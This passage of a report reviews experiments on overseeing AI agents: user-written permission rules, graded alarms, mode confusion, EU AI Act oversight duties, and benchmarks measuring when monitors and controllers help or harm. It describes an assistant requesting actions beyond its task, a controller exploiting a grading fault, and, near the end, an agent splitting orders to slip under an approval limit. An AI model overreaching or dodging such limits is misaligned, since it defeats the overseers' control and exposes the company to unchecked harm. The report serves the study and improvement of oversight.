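People with their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but the second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups lost few useful actions. Among people with their own rules, "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 required actions, and the other two groups let through 94% and 97%.

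The middle option, "ask first", explains most of the result. Participants chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. The assistant then asked about 199 cases of overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases ran automatically because someone had allowed the whole category.

Some participants may have been right to choose "ask first" for spending, sending and deleting, since each category included both required actions and overreach. But both of the actions that read private information were overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask first" for that category too. If everyone had chosen "never" for it and done everything else the same, the group would have stopped 54% of the overreach, about as much as the group with automatic review, without losing any required actions. The participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules.

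People in the rule-writing group also approved more of the assistant's requests to overreach, 67% compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison isn't clean, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since they spent about 9 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 in the group that approved everything. Yan didn't ask people for their reasons.

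Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. The assistant asked 31 people whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed. They may have been glad of the call. But participants had answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a request for the matching action, and in 24 of them the person approved it.

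In the automatic review, finding the doubtful actions was not enough to stop overreach. The model flagged all seven cases, but participants still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride and two requested deletions. An overseer who values the protection more than those three actions would do better without the human decision, at least on this short script.

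Writing rules reduced the number of decisions people had to make but did not reliably save time, because setup took about 31 seconds of the total. On a second day with the same rules, people would have needed about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything. The rules could therefore save time over longer use, though people who answer the same question every day may start approving without reading.

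The experiment had no real money or messages at stake, and the average participant finished in 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar among those assigned at random, but only 16 of them had written rules. Participants in all three groups said they had a high degree of control, so a company can't use its staff's confidence to judge whether a scheme works.

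Rules also depend on a program that recognises which actions they cover. Yan built one and tested it separately on 120 tools. With a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the program had low confidence reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The program was confident when it made most of its errors, so a middle option triggered by low confidence can't catch them.

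### Graded warnings for drivers

"Ask first" shows people the same kind of prompt whether the assistant is about to buy a lounge pass or read private messages. The prompt could instead show how serious or how likely the problem is. Psychologists have studied such graded warnings for decades. Their experiments vary only the warnings people receive, not the limits on the machine, so they can show whether people use several levels but not whether restricting the machine reduces harm.

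Single-stage warnings are known to have a weakness: they can become less useful when some are false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and reported hazards. When every video contained a hazard, a beep half a second before it began made people respond about 400 milliseconds sooner than with no beep. In a second experiment, half the videos were harmless and the beep sometimes sounded during them. The beep no longer helped people detect hazards, even in a group for whom it was right 80% of the time.

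Graded alerts may reduce this problem. Song and Wolfe cite a 2004 driving-simulator study by Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and responded inappropriately to unnecessary warnings less often. In a 2025 study by Shariatmadari and colleagues, a three-level collision warning improved sustained visual attention compared with a two-level one, but Song and Wolfe note that it is unclear how the three-level warning compares with a single-stage one. Both studies involved distracted drivers and a braking car ahead, which is a clearer danger than most of the states an overseer of a software agent must judge.

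### Likelihood alarms

A collision alert usually becomes more urgent as a car gets closer. A *likelihood alarm* instead shows the probability that something is wrong, which is more like the purchasing company's estimate p. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988, but their experiment had only four participants.

The main later experiments use a simulated chemical plant. Participants order chemicals, which takes mental arithmetic, while an imperfect alarm checks containers of the finished product. When the alarm signals a fault, they have a few seconds to decide whether to repair the container. The two tasks compete for attention, as they would for a buyer with other work.

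Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a binary alarm with a three-stage one with green, amber and red lights. In the binary system, 43% of alarms were right, and participants responded to about 70% of them. In the three-stage system, 88% of red alarms were right and participants responded to 99% of them, while 29% of amber warnings were right and participants responded to 31%. Participants trusted the three-stage system more and did better at both tasks when using it.

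Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) then added a fourth stage in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. The three-stage system's warning was now yellow, and the four-stage system also had an amber warning that was right half the time. They divided 44 students among the three systems. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The last two columns are estimates based on the response rates and each signal's accuracy, assuming people chose at random among identical signals.

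| Alarm system | Red alarms answered | Amber warnings answered | Yellow warnings answered | Needless repairs | Faults missed after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 38 of 68 | – | – | 22 | 13 |
| Three stages | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 10 | 12 |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 9 | 9 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, which matters more for safety, didn't differ significantly.

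The experiment's payoffs help explain this. A needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty, so a repair was worthwhile only if the signal was more likely right than wrong. With the binary alarm, the best policy was to ignore every alert, which would have led to about 29 errors. With three stages, the best policy was to repair only after a red alarm, which would have reduced that to about 17. A fourth stage couldn't improve on that, because an amber warning was as likely to be wrong as right. But people made about 22 errors with three stages and only 18 with four, so the extra stage seems to have made it easier to find a good policy.

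Most people treated yellow like green and amber much like red, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that they were using the four-stage system as a two-stage one with a stricter threshold. A later experiment in the same laboratory tested this with 60 students by adding a binary alarm that sounded only where the four-stage system would have shown amber or red. This stricter alarm led to the best decisions and the fewest missed faults. It stayed silent for about seven of the 30 faulty containers, but people responded to every alarm it gave. The four-stage system did better than the usual oversensitive binary alarm, but the three-stage system did not reliably do so.

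This is an argument for the purchasing company to move the threshold before adding a level. The argument is limited because faults were far more common in the laboratory than fraud would be among real orders, and missed faults and false alarms carried equal penalties. If a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm, the faults that a strict alarm misses become a serious drawback.

Other experiments give reasons for caution about extra levels. Student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) did no better with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one. In Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), 18 students searched baggage images for weapons with the help of an automatic detector. The detector had either two possible messages or four, and the set of four also expressed its confidence.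 When the detector was right 90% of the time, students separated dangerous bags from safe ones significantly better with two messages than with four, and with four they did worse than the detector would have done alone. The difference was not significant when the detector was right 70% or 80% of the time, but each of these groups had only six people.

Extra levels thus seem to help most when a single signal is often wrong and people have no quick way to check it. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people who could look at the raw data made better repair decisions with both the binary and the three-stage alarm, but checking took attention away from their other task only with the binary alarm. A company should probably give its buyer quick access to the evidence behind a warning, however many levels it chooses.

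### Losing track of the mode

Misreading a level is more dangerous when the level changes what the machine does than when it only gives a hint, as a yellow light does. A buyer who is wrong about the agent's current mode may act on a false belief about what it can do. He might skip his usual check of a supplier because he thinks the agent is still restricted to the approved list, when that restriction ended that morning. Or he might assume that the agent has ordered the pump, when it has only filled in the form and is waiting for him to send it.

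Researchers in aviation call this *mode confusion*. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) describes how a person can take an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Keeping track of the mode is harder when the automation can change it by itself, as in any scheme where a program sets the restrictions.

In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg during its approach, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. Both modes were reasonable, and the selected value looked much the same on the display in each.

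Designers can reduce this risk by showing what the agent can do now ("can recommend, cannot buy") instead of a mode's name, and by announcing every change. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode also help, because the buyer has fewer changes to follow. But each additional mode gives him another set of powers to remember, and he is most likely to forget a mode that the agent enters only twice a year.

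### Less practice at taking over

Middle modes can also make people worse at the override. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the difficult cases while taking away the routine work that would prepare them. A graduated scheme can take away even more of that practice, because it also handles moderately difficult cases without the person.

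Suppose the purchasing company has 100 doubtful orders a year, with probabilities of being good spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the losses used for Yao's rule, a binary overseer hands the buyer every order whose probability is below 5/6, or about 83 orders. With the approved list as a middle option, the buyer gets only those below 2/5, or 40. He gets about half as much practice, and only on the most suspicious orders.

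The company could keep him in practice by giving him some ordinary orders as well. But each good order he handles costs 4, and the list saves only about 59 over the year, so 15 practice orders would use up the benefit. Simulated cases would be cheaper, since no machine stands idle while he works on them.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation, suggests which middle modes carry the greatest risk. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them.

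By this measure, two modes that both leave the purchase to the buyer can have different effects. If the agent collects and compares offers, the buyer still has to choose one. If the agent fills in the order form and the buyer only has to send it, the agent has already selected the action, and the buyer may lose the habit of judging offers himself. The second mode could leave him less prepared to take over, even though it looks like close human control.

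The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, not schemes that switch between modes depending on the state. Switching might preserve skills better, since the buyer would sometimes do the whole job, or it might add confusion about which mode is active.

Longer periods of watching don't solve the problem either. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at prolonged passive monitoring because they can't stay vigilant. A buyer who spends the day watching an agent order paper may notice less than one who regularly places orders himself.

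### What Article 14 requires

For some systems, the law will set minimum conditions for the overseer's role. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
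- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The article neither requires nor forbids modes between allowing and overriding, as long as the override stays available. A mode could therefore be a problem if the overseer has to wait for the agent to finish before taking over.

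Middle modes also make the first requirement harder to meet, because an overseer has to understand what the system can do in every mode and know which mode is active. Training that covers only normal operation and the stop button would not teach this.

A system can offer all these powers and still provide little protection in practice. In Yan's experiment, everyone could deny every action the assistant asked about, yet most requests for overreach in the group with its own rules still went through. A provider that wants to show its oversight is effective should therefore measure, in each mode, how often overseers stop harmful actions and how often they block useful ones.

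The EU has postponed these duties through amendments that entered into force in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that buys pumps and printer paper would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants for the same company would.

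## Testing whether the middle mode earns its place

To find out how much a middle mode adds, a company has to run the same scheme with and without it. Published experiments often leave out this comparison, as the tests of CATWAY and NOD did.

### Removing only the middle mode

The purchasing company could test its approved list in five steps:

1. Mark the doubtful orders with one monitor, then assign them at random to a scheme with the list or a scheme without it. Keep the agent, tools and buyer the same.
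2. Choose the thresholds for both schemes on earlier orders, with equal care.
3. Give both schemes the same budget for interventions, such as the buyer's working hours.
4. For reference, simulate a scheme that never intervenes and one that intervenes equally often but at random moments.
5. Count harm, completed tasks, delay and human effort separately.

The binary threshold has a large effect on the result. Take again the 100 doubtful orders a year from the example about the buyer's practice. The scheme with the list, which sends the buyer 40 of them, has a total expected loss of about 107. The apparent benefit of the list depends on the binary scheme it competes with:

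| Binary scheme overrides orders below | Orders for the buyer | Expected loss | Apparent saving from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 392 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 300 | 193 |
| 5/6 | 83 | 167 | 59 |

If the company leaves the binary threshold at 0.5 because that seems a natural value, it will overestimate the list's benefit more than threefold. But the threshold of 0.4 is fair if the buyer has time for only 40 doubtful orders, because a binary scheme can then do no better and the list really does save 285. The company therefore has to decide which resource is scarce and give both schemes the same amount of it. Counting interventions wouldn't be enough, because the scheme with the list intervenes in about 95 orders, most of which don't involve the buyer.

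Comparing an overseer with the reference schemes shows whether its judgement contributes anything. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models direct a separate coding agent. Every model worked with the same agent, tools, budget and evaluation. In one reference condition the agent worked alone, and in another a program restated the original goal each time the agent paused. If a model does no better than this program, its guidance adds nothing beyond a reminder of the goal.

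### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded, and a change in the success rate combines both effects. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) counted rescued and spoiled tasks separately. A small critic model predicted whether an agent was about to fail. If the predicted risk was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

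The critic was accurate. Given one failing case and one successful case, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Tasks and agent | No intervention | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
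| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |

On HotPotQA, the warning did more damage than undoing the action for all three agents, although it seems milder. The best of six thresholds for undoing Qwen's actions gave 54%, still below the 57% without intervention. Intervening at random steps as often as the critic did gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

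If f is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils, then

change in success rate = f · r − (1 − f) · d

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate f is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, slightly above the threshold, so the pilot predicted a small benefit, and the full test found one. But the pilot's percentages are consistent with 16 rescued and 9 spoiled runs out of 150, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

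Some of the apparent rescues and losses are also just variation between runs. If an agent has an even chance of completing each task and is run twice without intervention, about half of the tasks it failed the first time will succeed the second time, and about half of those it completed will fail. The company should therefore run the unrestricted agent twice to measure how many outcomes change without intervention.

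### Better choices, worse results

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that restricts an agent for one turn to one kind of action: asking the user something, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent still chooses the particular question or tool call, so this is close to advisory restriction.

The researchers saved 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent uses tools for a user. From copies of each point, they forced each permitted kind of action for one turn, then let the agent finish without restrictions. They scored the 3,115 outcomes by giving credit for success and deducting for the interaction and for any critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the necessary authorisation.

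The controller was trained to predict these outcomes and rank the options at each point. Adding the ranking raised the average value of its choices by 0.0309. The controller gained 0.0092 over the best single kind of action, about 8% of what perfect choices would have gained, but it gained nothing on 89 new families of tasks.

The controller then supervised complete tasks. When it could intervene throughout, it changed 93% of the agent's decisions and lowered the overall score by 0.0707, even though its choices had looked better individually.

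The likely reason is that each recorded outcome came from one restricted turn followed by the agent's normal behaviour. In continuous use, the controller also restricts the turns that follow. Suppose an agent is ordering a pump, and at each of five points the best next step is to ask a question and then continue with the order. If the overseer forces a question at all five points, the agent asks five questions and never orders the pump. A test of single decisions can therefore support a claim about occasional restriction, but a company that plans to restrict its agent repeatedly has to test whole tasks.

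Liu and colleagues got better results by making the controller withdraw. When it proposed the same kind of action for the third time in a row, it handed the rest of the task back to the agent. It then changed 23% of decisions, and the score rose by 0.0344. A separate test varied the number of repeated proposals:

| Proposals before withdrawal | Original tasks: decisions changed | Original tasks: gain | New tasks: decisions changed | New tasks: gain |
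|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.038 | 10% | 0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.036 | 20% | 0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.035 | 32% | 0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

This doesn't show that the controller chose well. The controller gained 0.0279, and in the same test a fixed schedule that imposed one kind of action about as often gained 0.0082. The difference of 0.0197 could be zero (95% interval −0.0043 to 0.0437), and a repeat gave a smaller difference that could also be zero. Without this schedule for comparison, readers could easily have credited the whole gain to the controller's judgement.

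Safety also got worse with the withdrawal rule, even though the score rose. Critical errors became about 2 percentage points more common on the original tasks and 0.4 points more common on the new ones. The score still rose because the agent completed more of the intermediate goals. Methods that lowered the score had fewer critical errors. A company that adopted this controller to prevent unauthorised actions would have had more of them, and would have noticed only if it counted harm separately from success.

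### When the best action keeps changing

Liu and colleagues also repeated the forced actions in three labelling runs. The best action changed between runs at 345 of 725 shared decision points, or 48%, even though they had set the model to minimise randomness. Zhang and colleagues found less variation, with the best action changing between repeated runs at only 4% to 8% of the points they checked.

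A single run therefore can't establish that restriction was the right choice in a particular state, though averages can be more reliable. The controller's gain over the best single kind of action was small under all three sets of labels (0.0092, 0.0101 and 0.0131).

Unstable results also favour whichever scheme has more options. Suppose allowing, restricting and overriding each succeed half the time in some state, and a researcher tries each once. If the researcher then picks the best result in hindsight, choosing between allowing and overriding appears to succeed 75% of the time, and choosing among all three appears to succeed 87.5% of the time. Restricting, the middle mode, seems to add 12.5 percentage points but adds nothing. To avoid this error, the company has to choose the mode using one set of runs and measure the result on another.

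Wang and colleagues dealt with instability by keeping a multiple-choice question in their benchmark only if the same answer won under two replay schedules. This makes the questions dependable but removes close calls. Borderline states are often close calls, so a test of a middle mode should keep them and run each option several times.

### One replacement at the right moment

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test that penalises needless interventions and gives no credit for missed ones. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it issues refunds, cancels orders, sends e-mails and corrects stock records. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor model sees the work so far and either lets the action proceed or replaces it with another. The supervisor can replace only one action per run, and the agent then continues alone, which makes the replacement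 a one-step override.

To score an intervention, the program restores the state just before it and has the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. The score is the difference in success rates, minus 5 points for the interruption. A supervisor that lets a failing run continue gets zero for it. The comparison with the original action is necessary because agents often recover without help. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a random step of failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

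Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Net score | Gain on failing runs | Failing runs with intervention | Successful runs with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
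| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in nearly all the failing runs, so their scores differed mainly because of when and how they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or record before going on, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still make its mistake later, after the supervisor had used its only intervention.

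The same model did much better at correcting failures afterwards. When it saw the complete run and knew that the run had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it corrected runs live. A company therefore shouldn't choose a live overseer by how well it explains past failures, though the other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference.

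The net scores also depend on how common failure is. In this test, 71% of runs were heading for failure. If only 5% were, the same results would give Gemini a net score of about 2.4 and GPT-6 Luna about 0.6. Below a failure rate of about 3%, GPT-6 Luna would do more harm than good.

Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose outcome rarely changed when they replayed them, so the results are weaker evidence about runs with less predictable outcomes. The experiment shows that replacing a single action can help, but because no supervisor could hand over the whole task, it doesn't show whether this is better than a complete takeover.

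### How many decisions a test needs

Borderline states are uncommon, which makes a middle mode expensive to test. Suppose that 20% of borderline decisions fail under the binary scheme and the company hopes that restriction will reduce this to 15%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (80% *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of decisions needed in each arm of the test is about

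n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

If 5% of all decisions are borderline, the company needs about 18,000 decisions per arm to find 900 borderline ones. The total depends strongly on the size of the improvement:

| Failures with restriction | Borderline decisions per arm | All decisions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 15% | 900 | 18,000 |
| 18% | 6,000 | 120,000 |

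The company should compare failures only among the borderline decisions. If the comparison includes the other 95%, and those fail 2% of the time in both schemes, restriction lowers the overall failure rate from 2.9% to 2.65%, and detecting that difference would take about 68,000 decisions per arm. The monitor has to mark borderline decisions before the company assigns them to a scheme, because otherwise the company could identify the restricted orders in one arm but not their counterparts in the other.

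Related decisions also provide less information than independent ones. If each task contains ten borderline decisions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 1,700 per arm. Liu and colleagues found a gain in 20 of 22 test splits, but the splits reused the same 82 task families. When they resampled whole families, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.019 to 0.080, so the controller may not help on new families.

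Replaying the same state under both schemes can considerably reduce the number needed. If restriction prevents a failure in 7% of borderline states and causes one in 2%, about 280 states are enough, each tested both ways. Variation between runs raises this number. The method also works only where the company can restore the earlier state, which it can do in a simulation but not after a supplier has received an order.

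A test of this size can still miss rare, serious harm. Even if none of 900 restricted orders led to a fraudulent payment, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 300.

### Signs of a failing middle mode

After the test, the company should keep monitoring its scheme, and one warning sign is that the overseer hardly ever uses the middle mode. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, the controller chose to ask the user in only 0.36% of decisions, although missed opportunities to ask accounted for 45% of its shortfall. Adjusting the controller to choose rare actions more often lowered the value of its choices, because it couldn't identify when asking would help. The company should therefore check that the monitor can identify the states where the middle mode would help before it widens the band.

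It is also a bad sign if the overseer uses the middle mode for everything. In a second environment, a controller from the same study chose to hand over the task in all 6,771 decisions because of a fault in the grading. The researchers had cut the trial runs short, and the grader gave zero to every run that hadn't ended by itself. Only a handover ended a run immediately, so only a handover could score. A company that sees such a pattern should check how it measured outcomes before blaming the overseer or the mode.

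A middle mode can also delay necessary overrides. If the company restricts an agent that is already paying a fraudulent supplier, the log records a prompt response while the damage continues. The company should therefore measure the time from the first harmful action to the override and compare it with the time under the binary scheme. An average can be misleading, since one alert five steps early and another five steps late average to zero error.

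Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, show that a monitor can detect most harmful runs and still time its alerts poorly. They marked the first harmful step in artificial records of coding agents. A monitor with 847 rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those alerts came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. Random timing achieved 24%. Most of the monitor's alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so an overseer acting on them would have restricted harmless work.

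Finally, the agent may adjust its behaviour to stay just inside the limit. Suppose the company requires approved suppliers for orders above 2,000 euros. The agent might split a 3,600-euro order into two of 1,800, which avoids the restriction but leaves the risk unchanged. The company can look for a growing cluster of orders just below the limit, and for several orders of the same item within a few days. Some of these orders may reflect real savings. To check, the company can lower the limit to 1,500 euros in a simulation and see whether the cluster moves to just below the new limit.
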